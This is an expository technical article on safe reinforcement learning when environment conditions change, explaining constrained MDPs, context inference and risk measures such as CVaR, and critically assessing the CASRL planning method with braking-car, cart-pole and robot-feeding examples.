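# Safe reinforcement learning in changing environments: context-aware methods and what their safety guarantees cover

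## Why a safe policy can become unsafe when conditions change

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error and must keep harm below a stated limit. An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a car or a robot arm. Most methods assume that the environment will keep behaving as it did in training. But roads get wet, motors wear out and traffic gets heavier, and a controller that was safe in training can then do damage even if its code has no faults. Context-aware methods estimate the current conditions from recent experience and adjust the agent's behaviour to match. Whether this is enough depends on how "safe" is defined and how soon the agent can detect a change.

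The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Usually a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 scales a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

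Designers could fold safety into the reward by subtracting points for accidents, but then a large enough payoff buys an accident. A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps a separate account. It adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$, a number charged when the agent does something unsafe, and a limit $d$ on the expected total. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, allow several costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem is

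$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

In one benchmark, a simulated running robot receives a reward for moving forward and a cost of 1 for each step in which its speed exceeds about 3.21 m/s.

The average $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is taken over trajectories, which depend on both the policy and the transition probabilities $p$. A policy's expected cost therefore depends on the dynamics. If $p$ changes, a policy that met the limit may exceed it even if the policy is unchanged.

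### The same gap on a dry road and a wet one

A car that brakes at full force from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Suppose an agent has learned on dry roads to drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 20 metres of clear road in front of it. At a friction coefficient of 0.7 the car stops in about 16.4 metres, with 3.6 to spare. Rain halves the coefficient to 0.35, and the stopping distance doubles to about 32.8 metres. After 20 metres the car is still moving at over 9 m/s, and it hits whatever is there. (The sum leaves out any delay before the brakes act, which would add 15 metres per second of delay.)

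The agent's inputs may not change either. If it observes only position, speed and gap, it can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one until the car brakes. The 20-metre rule works only down to a coefficient of friction of about 0.57, but the rule doesn't include that limit.

A fixed gap of 33 metres would be longer than necessary on dry roads and too short on ice, where the car would need about 115 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.1. Any fixed gap is safe only up to the worst condition its designer considered. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes the same trade-off in training methods. Policies trained against the worst case act very conservatively and perform less well in ordinary cases. Policies trained on a random mix of conditions (domain randomization) learn what works on average, which is often suboptimal in a particular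 environment. An agent that could tell a wet road from a dry one would avoid both problems by keeping the longer gap only when needed, or by slowing in the wet to about 11.7 m/s, the highest speed from which it could stop within 20 metres.

### What changes, and when

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Coursey et al., 2026) defines a non-stationary environment as one whose dynamics, rewards or safety costs change over time, and it lets the cost limits change as well. The survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers set a limit of 40 miles per hour based on test conditions. Keeping to that limit can be dangerous on a highway with a higher speed limit, and 40 miles per hour is much too fast off-road. Even an agent that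 adapts its driving perfectly can be unsafe if it keeps obeying a limit set for other conditions.

It also matters whether conditions change between episodes or during one. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one drive. If the weather changes only between drives, the agent has a whole drive under constant conditions in which to work out what they are. If it changes during a drive, evidence from before the change misleads the agent afterwards. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases in one model with two time counters, one that restarts with each episode and one that runs through the agent's whole lifetime. In this model, hidden "change factors" evolve by their own function, which is smooth for gradual change such as tyre wear and piecewise constant for abrupt change such as a patch of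 ice. The model assumes that abrupt changes within an episode happen at the same steps every time, which is not the case on real roads.

Biedenkapp expects sudden and gradual changes to have different causes. When a robot steps off a pavement onto grass, the friction changes suddenly, then stays roughly constant until the surface changes again. The robot's own actions, by contrast, drain its battery gradually.

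Experiments often make the problem easier than it would be in use. Coursey and colleagues abruptly remove or restore a limb of their simulated robot every million steps. To study learning separately from detection, they assume that the agent knows when each change occurs. The experiments therefore don't test whether an agent would notice the missing limb in time.

Some theory papers use "non-stationary" for a much milder kind of change. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analyses a "finite-horizon constrained non-stationary MDP" in which the transition probabilities $P_h$ depend on the step $h$ within the episode. Every episode uses the same sequence $P_1, \dots, P_H$. If the road turns slippery at step 10, it does so in every episode, so the agent can learn this by repetition. Adding a step counter to the state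 would make the problem stationary. A guarantee proved in this setting does not cover changes between episodes, such as a road that is dry for a thousand episodes and wet in the next.

### Context and hidden parameters

The *context* is the set of conditions that determine how the environment currently behaves. A contextual MDP, as Biedenkapp describes it, is a family of MDPs, one for each value of the context $c$. They share the same states and actions, but the transition probabilities, rewards and distribution of starting states depend on $c$. For safe learning, the safety cost has to depend on $c$ too.

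An agent sometimes cannot solve a problem without knowing the context, as a toy example from Biedenkapp shows. The example has two contexts and two actions, and the reward is 1 if the action and the context differ and 0 if they match. The problem is trivial for an agent that knows the context. An agent that doesn't cannot work out which action is right, however long it trains, because the same action in the same state is right half the time (if the contexts are equally common). Driving is less extreme, but a fixed rule such as "keep 20 metres" is also right in some contexts and wrong in others.

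A sensor sometimes supplies the context directly, but more often the agent must infer it. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced the standard model for that case, the hidden-parameter MDP. Its example is a batter who picks up bats of different lengths and weights. The dynamics take the form $T(s' \mid s,a,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a short list of unobserved quantities, such as the bat's length or, for a car, friction. At the start of each task, $\theta$ is drawn from a prior distribution. If the agent knew $\theta$, it would face an ordinary MDP, so it only has to estimate those few quantities for each new bat instead of learning the dynamics from scratch.

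It finds them by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over $\theta$, and updating it after every transition. In Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's implementation, the belief is a bell curve. For a single parameter, each transition adds $f^2/\sigma^2$ to the belief's precision (one over its variance), where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $f$ measures how strongly the parameter affects the outcome of that action in that state. Precision therefore builds up over time, but a transition in which the parameter makes no difference adds nothing. For example, a car's controller learns almost nothing about friction while cruising along a straight road. It learns about friction when the car brakes or turns hard, but it needs that information before those manoeuvres to carry them out safely.

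The 2013 model makes two assumptions that matter for safety: the parameter stays fixed for the whole task, and the agent knows when a new task has begun. The second assumption holds for a batter who picks up a new bat, but it can fail for a driver who doesn't see black ice. Later versions drop the first assumption. For example, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the hidden parameter its own transition probability, so it can change during an episode.

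### Why the agent is most exposed just after a change

In context-aware methods, the agent repeatedly collects transitions (records of a state, an action and the next state), infers the context from them and adjusts its behaviour. The algorithm in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) is typical. The agent keeps a sliding window of its latest transitions, and a neural network, the encoder, turns the window into a short vector that represents the context. Training the encoder to make this vector useful for predicting the next state encourages it to capture what distinguishes one regime from another. The agent then uses the vector to estimate the risk of its next action and replaces the action if the risk is too high. Other methods adjust behaviour at a different point, for example by planning with a model that takes the inferred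 context as an input.

The cycle is least reliable just after a change, when the window still contains readings from the old conditions. Suppose the car estimates friction by averaging its last 20 readings, and the road turns wet. After ten wet readings, the average is 0.525, which implies a stopping distance of about 22 metres when the true distance is 33. The old readings don't leave the window completely until the car has taken 20 wet ones. An agent that assumes friction is fixed and averages over its whole history does far worse. After 100 dry readings, ten wet ones lower its estimate only to 0.67, and it expects to stop in 17 metres. It is also more confident than before the change, because its calculated precision rises with every reading.

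A shorter window reacts faster but is more sensitive to noise, so the agent will sometimes brake as if it were raining when it is not. Every window length involves this trade-off. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) formalises it with a detector that minimises the delay before the agent registers an unforeseen change, while allowing the rate of false alarms to be bounded. Even the minimum delay is above zero, and during it the agent acts on the wrong context.

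The harm the delay can do depends on the size of the change. Tomashevskiy bounds the probability of violating the safety requirement by $\alpha + L\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the probability under the old context, $\delta$ is the distance between the old and new contexts, and the constant $L$ measures how sensitive safety is to context. The bound assumes that the dynamics and the safety cost vary smoothly with the context. The braking example, taken literally, breaks this assumption because the car stops in time at a coefficient of 0.58 but not at 0.57. Real-world noise makes such transitions more gradual, but where they are sharp, $L$ is large and the bound is not very informative.

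Direct measurements of the danger after a change are harder to find than the argument suggests. Tomashevskiy tested agents on a simulated highway merge with switching traffic regimes. The baseline agent, which had no safety mechanism, committed violations in 6.90% of steps during the first 1,000 steps after a switch and in 6.98% between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. But the traffic switched regime with probability one half at every step, so about 500 more switches occurred in every 1,000 steps, and they were as frequent in the later period as in the earlier one. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows overlap with other switches. The experiment therefore cannot show whether violations cluster after an isolated change, and the case that they do rests mainly on arithmetic about how evidence accumulates.

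### How strict a safety requirement can be

The CMDP limits only an average, the weakest requirement in common use, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent chooses repeatedly between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right, which stops both. If expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages exactly 5, but it exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and reaches 10 or more in about a sixth. If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is exactly 5 in every episode.

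Even "zero violation" can refer to averages. Liu and colleagues use the term to mean that, with high probability, the policy in every episode has an *expected* cost within the limit. The actual cost of any single episode may still exceed the limit.

A stricter requirement is that the probability of the agent entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode must be at most $\xi$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint. Engineers often find it easier to interpret than a limit on an expected total, but it is hard to optimise directly. A CMDP can enforce it indirectly by assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 to each unsafe step and capping the expected total at $\xi$. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost constraint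 is therefore not always weaker than a chance constraint.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one such method. For a run whose steps are numbered 0 to $T$ and a tolerated probability $\delta$, it assigns a penalty of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each step in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each step in a safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. A policy that meets this requirement has at most probability $\delta$ of ever being in an unsafe state during the run. With discounting, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. The requirement is stricter than the chance constraint it enforces. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps meets a 1% chance constraint, but the method would reject it because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, above the limit of 0.01.

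What a chance constraint ignores is how bad the bad episodes are. Tail-risk limits address this, usually through *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, start from the value at risk at level $\alpha$, the smallest number that the cost $Z$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. They then define

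$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.95$ this is the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes. (The wording is a trap here, since Chow and colleagues themselves write of the worst "$\alpha$-fraction" where their formula gives the worst $1-\alpha$.) Suppose that out of 100 episodes 95 cost nothing, four cost 10 and one costs 100. The mean is 1.4 and the CVaR at 0.95 is 28. If the worst episode cost 10,000 instead, a rule that at most 5% of episodes may cost more than 5 would still pass the policy, while the CVaR would rise to 2,008. A cap on CVaR also caps the mean, and it keeps the probability of exceeding the cap to at most $1-\alpha$.

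The strictest requirement is that $c(s,a)$ stay within its threshold with probability one at every step. Wachi and colleagues note that meeting it usually lowers reward.

We can apply all four to the braking agent. Suppose each trip includes one emergency stop, a collision has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.1 wherever one applies. The agent keeps its 20-metre gap throughout.

| Requirement | 5% of trips wet | Every trip wet |
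|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.1 | 0.05, passes | 1, fails |
| Probability of a collision at most 0.1 | 0.05, passes | 1, fails |
| CVaR at 0.95 at most 0.1 | 1, fails | 1, fails |
| No collision at any step | fails | fails |

When a few trips are wet, the agent crashes on all of them but still meets the two weaker requirements, because the dry trips bring down the average crash rate. It fails the two stricter requirements, which reveals the problem before the weather gets wetter, but only because some trips were wet. If every trip had been dry, the agent would have met all four requirements.

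A safety requirement must specify when it starts to apply and what it applies to. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety during training from those that reach it only after convergence, when learning has settled. If the environment keeps changing, learning may never converge, so a guarantee that starts at convergence may never take effect. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* distinguishes requirements on the policy, such as a limit on expected cost, from requirements on single actions, which a shield can enforce by checking each proposed action and replacing unsafe ones. Checking actions gives quicker protection, but it requires knowing which states are safe, and that can change with the conditions. In a survey of methods for changing environments, Tomashevskiy found that all but two offer only soft guarantees,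 which tolerate some violations, and cites this difficulty as one reason.

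## Planning with an inferred context: CASRL

An agent can only avoid danger it predicts, and a model trained under old conditions may predict badly under new ones. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CASRL, an early method for this problem. CASRL infers the current conditions from the transitions recorded so far, simulates many possible plans under them and steers away from those that look unsafe. The paper's motivating example is a care robot that brings medicine to a patient's mouth and must not touch the patient. Patients move in different ways, so the robot needs some idea of how the current patient moves before it can plan a safe path.

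The formal setting is a hidden-parameter MDP with safety constraints, where each episode has a new $\theta$. The designer specifies a set of safe states $\mathcal{S}_{safe}$ and a set of safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{safe}$, and the agent should maximize reward while staying inside both at every step. This is the strictest kind of requirement, but the planner uses a weaker one that limits the predicted probability of leaving the safe set at each step.

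### A fixed model and a learned correction

CASRL learns to predict the next state and plans with those predictions. Chen and colleagues chose this over learning a policy directly because it needs less data, and data about accidents is scarce and expensive. The prediction is a sum of two parts:

$$s' = s'_h + s'_g, \qquad s'_h \sim h(\cdot \mid s,a), \qquad s'_g \sim g(\cdot \mid s,a,C).$$

The *prior model* $h$ comes from a simulator or the equations of physics and does not account for current conditions. The *disturbance model* $g$ corrects $h$'s predictions. It also takes as input $C$, the record of all transitions so far in the episode.

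Suppose the braking car's prior model $h$ assumes a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and so predicts that a tenth of a second of full braking reduces speed by about 0.69 m/s. On a wet road the car actually loses only 0.34 m/s, so $g$ must learn to add about 0.34 m/s to the predicted speed whenever recent braking has been weak. While the car cruises, $h$ is right on either surface and the correction is close to zero. Learning this difference is easier than learning to drive from scratch, at least while real conditions stay fairly close to those $h$ assumes.

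### From past transitions to a distribution over dynamics

The disturbance model has to accept any number of past transitions, estimate its own uncertainty and handle many state variables. Chen and colleagues used an *attentive neural process*, a neural network that learns from many small regression problems how to solve new ones. Given a few input-output pairs from an unfamiliar function, it returns a distribution over what the function could be. In CASRL each episode is one such problem. The inputs are states and actions, the outputs describe what happened next, and the hidden parameter determines the function. Chen and colleagues chose this network over Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for learning functions with uncertainty estimates, because Gaussian processes scale poorly with dimension and data. They also rejected methods that keep a separate model for each kind of condition,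 since the number of models can grow very large.

The network first encodes each recorded transition as a vector. An attention mechanism lets each encoding take account of the others, and the network then averages them into one summary, $l_C$. From this summary it computes a bell curve for a short hidden vector $z$, which has eight numbers in the experiments and does the job of $\theta$. Finally, a decoder turns $z$ and the current state and action into a distribution over the output. Averaging over $z$ gives

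$$g(y \mid x, C) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, q(z \mid l_C)\, dz,$$

where $x$ is the state and action and $y$ is the output. The prediction is therefore uncertain for two reasons: the decoder allows for noise, and the agent doesn't know $z$ exactly. With few or uninformative transitions the curve $q(z \mid l_C)$ should be wide, and it should narrow as evidence arrives. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris update their belief by a formula, whereas here the network has learned the update from examples and performs it in one pass, with no further training during the episode.

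Averaging also makes the summary independent of the order of the transitions. This is harmless while $\theta$ stays fixed. But if the road turns wet halfway through a drive, the network cannot give the latest transitions more weight, because they carry no time stamps.

To train the network, CASRL takes transitions recorded under one setting of $\theta$ and splits them into a context set $C$ and a target set $T$. The network should assign a high probability to the target outputs given the context set. The integral is too hard to compute, but multiplying and dividing inside it by $q(z \mid l_T)$, the belief that the targets themselves would produce, gives a lower bound by Jensen's inequality:

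$$\log g(y_T \mid x_T, C) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid l_T)}\big[\log p(y_T \mid x_T, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid l_T)\,\|\,q(z \mid l_C)\big).$$

Training maximises the right-hand side, the *evidence lower bound*. Its first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It penalises the encoder when the distribution it infers from the context set differs from the one it infers from the targets. The encoder thus learns to predict, from a few transitions, what other transitions from the same episode would show.

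The second term also discourages overconfidence. Suppose the targets give one coordinate of $z$ a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the belief from the context set is centred one unit away. The penalty is 2 if that belief also has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only about 0.82 if its standard deviation is 1. But training averages this penalty over the conditions in the training data, so the uncertainty estimates may be badly off under other conditions.

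Unsafe transitions are rare, so ordinary sampling leaves the model least accurate where accuracy matters most for planning. Chen and colleagues therefore put each batch's unsafe transitions into the target set first, then fill the context and target sets with randomly chosen safe ones. In the feeding task, this *prioritised sampling* reduced one-step prediction error in unsafe states without changing accuracy in safe states. However, the disturbance model can learn to predict accidents under new conditions only from unsafe transitions that have already happened under those conditions.

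### How the planner picks an action

CASRL uses model predictive control (MPC): it plans several steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again. Chen and colleagues solve the planning problem by sampling because exact solution is intractable and the usual approximations have drawbacks. Some treat the future state as a single bell curve, which fails when it could end up in one of several distinct places. Standard optimisation software, for its part, may run out of time and return no plan at all. At each step CASRL instead does the following:

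1. It draws a batch of candidate action sequences, each covering the next 20 steps.
2. It simulates each sequence $N$ times with the full model, drawing from $h$ and $g$ at every step and adding the results. It then simulates the sequence again with $h$ alone.
3. It adds up the predicted reward and subtracts a penalty for every step that looks unsafe.
4. It ranks the sequences by conditional value at risk (CVaR), so that bad outcomes count for more than good ones.
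5. It executes the first action of the best sequence, adds the resulting transition to $C$ and begins again.

The cross-entropy method generates the candidates in the first step. It keeps a probability distribution over action sequences and shifts it towards those that scored well, so later samples concentrate on promising plans. CASRL carries this distribution over from one time step to the next and resets it at the start of each episode.

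The score of an action sequence $A$ is

$$\bar R(A) = \sum_t \big[ r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, n_t \big],$$

where $n_t$ counts the safety checks that step $t$ fails. A probability of an unsafe state above $\delta$ adds 1 under the full model and another 1 under the prior model alone, and an action outside $\mathcal{A}_{safe}$ also adds 1. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to at least the largest absolute reward times the horizon, so that no amount of reward should make up for one extra violation. This works for their cart-pole task, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. A 20-step plan can earn at most 20 there, and a single penalty of 20 wipes that out. In the feeding task rewards can be negative too, so the totals of two plans can differ by twice as much, and $\lambda$ would have to be twice the stated minimum to rule out such a trade.

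CVaR here means the average score over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, so a smaller $\alpha$ is more cautious (the opposite of the convention of Chow and colleagues). The penalties depend on what share of a sequence's simulated trajectories is unsafe, so every trajectory of that sequence carries the same penalty, which lowers the CVaR by exactly that amount. By this definition, CVaR makes the robot careful about losing reward, for example by spilling the medicine, while its avoidance of contact depends on $\delta$ and $\lambda$.

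The planner also has no fallback action. If every candidate plan breaks a constraint, it takes the one with the best penalised score, which is usually the one with the fewest unsafe steps. The penalty is the same for a light touch as for a hard collision. The agent will therefore sometimes carry out a plan that its own model predicts to be unsafe. Chen and colleagues present always having a plan as an advantage over standard solvers, and it may be one for a robot in motion.

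The search method also affects safety. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) compared three planners on simulated navigation tasks. A version of the cross-entropy method designed for constraints had the fewest violations over the first 10,000 training steps, but earned slightly less reward than the plain version or random search. Setting a very low target for violations reduced its reward sharply.

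A subtler problem is that each simulated step in the published pseudocode makes a fresh draw from $g$, which implies a fresh draw of $z$, as if the pole changed length 20 times a second. The length is actually fixed, so an error about it pushes the prediction the same way at every step. If each step contributes an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total error over 20 steps has a standard deviation of $20\sigma$ when the error is constant, but only about $4.5\sigma$ when the errors are independent, because they largely cancel. The simulated trajectories could therefore spread far too little, and the planner would miss some of the danger. Drawing $z$ once per trajectory would avoid this.

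### Checking plans against the prior model as well

The penalty based on the prior model $h$ is meant for the early stage of learning, when $g$ has little data and its corrections may be very inaccurate. Starting from the true current state, the planner runs each action sequence through $h$ alone, without those corrections, and penalises the sequence if the predicted trajectory leaves the safe set. A plan avoids all penalties only if both models predict that it is safe.

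How much protection this gives depends on which way $h$ is wrong. If the prior model assumes a dry road, the car's 20-metre gap passes the check even in the rain, when the car needs a larger one. If it assumes an icy road, the same gap fails the check in any weather, so the car keeps far back even on dry days. The penalty does not fade as $g$ improves, so an over-cautious prior model restricts the agent permanently.

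Chen and colleagues tested the check by removing it. The check greatly reduced the violation rate during training, with minimal loss of return. Both of their prior models describe the middle of the range of conditions, so $h$ is never very far off, which favours the check. The check would help less if a designer guessed the typical conditions wrongly.

### The cart-pole and the feeding robot

The first experiment is a standard control problem in which a pole is hinged to a cart on a rail, and the agent must swing the pole upright by pushing the cart. The second uses a simulator of assistive robots, in which a robot arm carries medicine to the mouth of a patient whose head moves forward and rotates.

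| | Cart-pole | Feeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of state and action | 4 and 1 | 23 and 7 |
| Control rate | 20 per second | 10 per second |
| Planning horizon | 20 steps (1 second) | 20 steps (2 seconds) |
| Violation | pole angle outside −10° to 225° | contact with the patient |
| Pre-training | pole length 0.6 m, pole and cart 0.6 kg each | patient keeps still |
| Later episodes | each drawn evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 | forward speed from −1 to 1, three rotation speeds from −2 to 2 |

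The angle limits force the pole up on one side and let it pass upright by at most 10°. (The published units for the patient's movements are all degrees per second, which can't be right for forward motion.) Every algorithm first trained in a simulator without disturbances or safety constraints, so that it encountered many safe and unsafe states. It then continued learning with the constraints in force and new conditions in each episode. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment with 10 random seeds and set $\delta = 0$, which penalises a step if even one simulated trajectory is unsafe at that step. They measured safety as the share of time steps that violated the constraints and plotted the results as curves and heatmaps.

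The experiments compared CASRL with three existing algorithms. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) learns a policy directly and moves it back into the safe region after each update. It needed far more data than the others, so the paper reports only its best result after convergence, and even that was limited because PCPO cannot adapt to the disturbances. PETS plans with a set of learned models, much as CASRL does, but doesn't infer the conditions. It did best in most environments early on and then stopped improving. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a model that can fit new conditions after a few further training steps, which it takes on recent data during the episode. CASRL had higher returns and fewer violations than MAML, especially in the feeding task.

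Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. MAML retrains a large network at every step, which is sensitive to the learning rate, and it gives no estimate of uncertainty. The experiment doesn't show whether either of these or CASRL's fixed prior model explains the gap. Later evidence suggests that retraining during use isn't the main problem. *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning* (2025) combines a fixed model, a meta-learned correction and MPC, and its controller stabilised a simulated cart-pole in 100 of 100 trials, compared with 98% for an ordinary learned correction. However, keeping a pole up is easier than swinging it up between angle limits, and the result is about stabilisation, not safety violations.

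The feeding experiment lacks a simpler baseline that receives the last two observations. The robot observes the position and orientation of the patient's head but not its speed, which is what varies between episodes. A model with two consecutive observations could compute the speed by subtraction. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell how much of CASRL's advantage over PETS comes from the neural process and how much from having any memory.

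Pre-training helped both CASRL and MAML, but it helped CASRL more, as expected, since CASRL takes both its starting point and its second safety check from the prior model. In the feeding runs, the violation rate was misleadingly low at first because the robot hadn't yet learned to control its arm well enough to get near the patient. The rate jumped early in training, once the robot could.

After training, Chen and colleagues tested the agents across the whole range of conditions. In the cart-pole task, most violations occurred at the corners of the range, where the dynamics differ most from the middle. Corners are rare when the three quantities vary independently. If a corner means that all three lie within 0.1 of an end of their range, only one episode in 64 falls there. An agent that spent half of every such episode in violation would raise its average violation rate by just 0.8 percentage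 points. In the feeding task, violations clustered where the head moved forward quickly. Chen and colleagues point out that forward movement shortens the distance to the robot. The prior model may add to the problem because it represents the patient as still, and so underestimates the risk when the patient moves toward the robot.

All these tests used the same ranges as the training episodes, so the "unseen environments" were new combinations of familiar values. *MESA* (2021), another method for safe adaptation, had a harder test, in which agents trained with poles between 0.4 and 0.8 long had to balance one of length 1. Because CASRL had violations at the edges of its own range, there is little reason to expect good results beyond it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits: noisy image inputs would enlarge the space of disturbances, the neural process may predict poorly in complex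 environments, and the network, particularly the size of $z$, could be difficult to tune.

### What the safety constraint covers

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that constraints "are used for guarantees of safety in uncertain environments", but they prove no bound on how often the real system leaves the safe set, and violations occurred in both experiments. The constraint applies to the model's predictions, so how well it keeps the real system safe depends on how accurate those predictions are.

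Even under the model, $\delta = 0$ doesn't mean zero risk. Suppose the model gives a plan a 5% chance of being unsafe at some step. With 20 simulated trajectories, all 20 will be safe at that step about 36% of the time, and the plan will pass. The planner also compares many sequences and keeps the one with the best score, which favours plans whose simulated trajectories happened to turn out well.

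To get from the model to the real system, one needs a limit on the model's error. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show what such a proof requires. They draw $M$ complete versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process, simulate each policy under every version and accept it only if its expected cost meets a tightened limit in all of them. Each version stays the same for a whole trajectory, so errors build up as they would in reality. If $M$ is large enough, then with high probability at least one version lies within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. Lowering the cost limit by

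$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta \sqrt{d_x}\, \frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

covers the remaining gap, where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. With high probability, every policy the agent runs then meets the true limit, even during learning.

With four state variables, 20 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the formula gives $\Delta_\zeta = 8{,}000\,\zeta$. To keep the limit from dropping by more than 0.1, one of the sampled versions would have to match the truth to within about 0.00001. The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case figure and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

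Their assumptions would also be hard to meet in CASRL's setting. The designer must know a limit on how far the true dynamics can differ from the prior model, and must have at least one policy that is safe for all dynamics within that limit. For the cart-pole, the designer would need a controller, before the episode starts, that is safe for every pole in the range. Most importantly, the true dynamics must stay the same in all episodes, because the proof pools data across them. CASRL's environment draws new dynamics for each episode, so the theorem doesn't apply. Where the theorem does apply, it limits only expected cost.

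The experiments support CASRL's decision to plan with uncertainty. When Vignola and colleagues enforced the constraint only on the average model, the agent violated it in both the pendulum and cart-pole swing-up tasks, while the version that checked every sample stayed within the limit throughout. On a real remote-controlled race car, relying on the average estimate also led to higher costs during training. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) similarly reports that, over 100 cart-pole runs, variants that ignored the model's uncertainty could not guarantee safety.

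Even a perfect model wouldn't remove the danger, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road, plans one second ahead and has an obstacle 15.5 metres in front of it. If it keeps its speed, it covers 15 metres and hits nothing, so the plan passes. But the car needs 16.4 metres to stop, so it is already too late to brake. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses this with an initial controller that can keep the system inside a known set of states despite disturbances. It also confines plans to regions where the learned model is certain. CASRL has neither safeguard and relies on the horizon being long enough for the task.

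Chen and colleagues also assume that the safe sets are given and fixed. "Don't touch the patient" is a reasonable rule for any patient, but a speed limit or a following distance may need to change with the conditions, and CASRL cannot change it. They further assume that conditions change only between episodes, and they write that the method extends easily to other periods of constant conditions. The extension is easy if the agent receives a signal when a new period begins, because it can then empty its record $C$. There is no such signal when a patient starts to turn in the middle of a feed. Even at the start of an episode the record is empty, so the agent chooses its first actions using only the prior model and whatever average correction the network has learned.

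Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe the limits of a related method more carefully. Their agent also infers conditions from its history, and it compares the predicted future cost of each action with the remaining safety budget. They call the resulting margin a "soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate". They prove that the margin at the next step is at least the current margin minus the sum of the error in the cost estimate and a term proportional to the error in the predicted next state. CASRL's planner has comparable errors, but no theorem bounds how much they reduce safety.

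### Comparisons in later work

Later papers cite CASRL more often than they test it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calls it one of the closest existing methods and gives the most direct comparison. CASRL uses the inferred context mainly to plan under present conditions, whereas his method also forecasts future contexts. That difference is real, but he describes it without running CASRL. In his paper on adjustment speed, he also fairly criticizes methods of this kind for generally lacking a criterion for when conditions are changing too fast for the agent to adapt safely.

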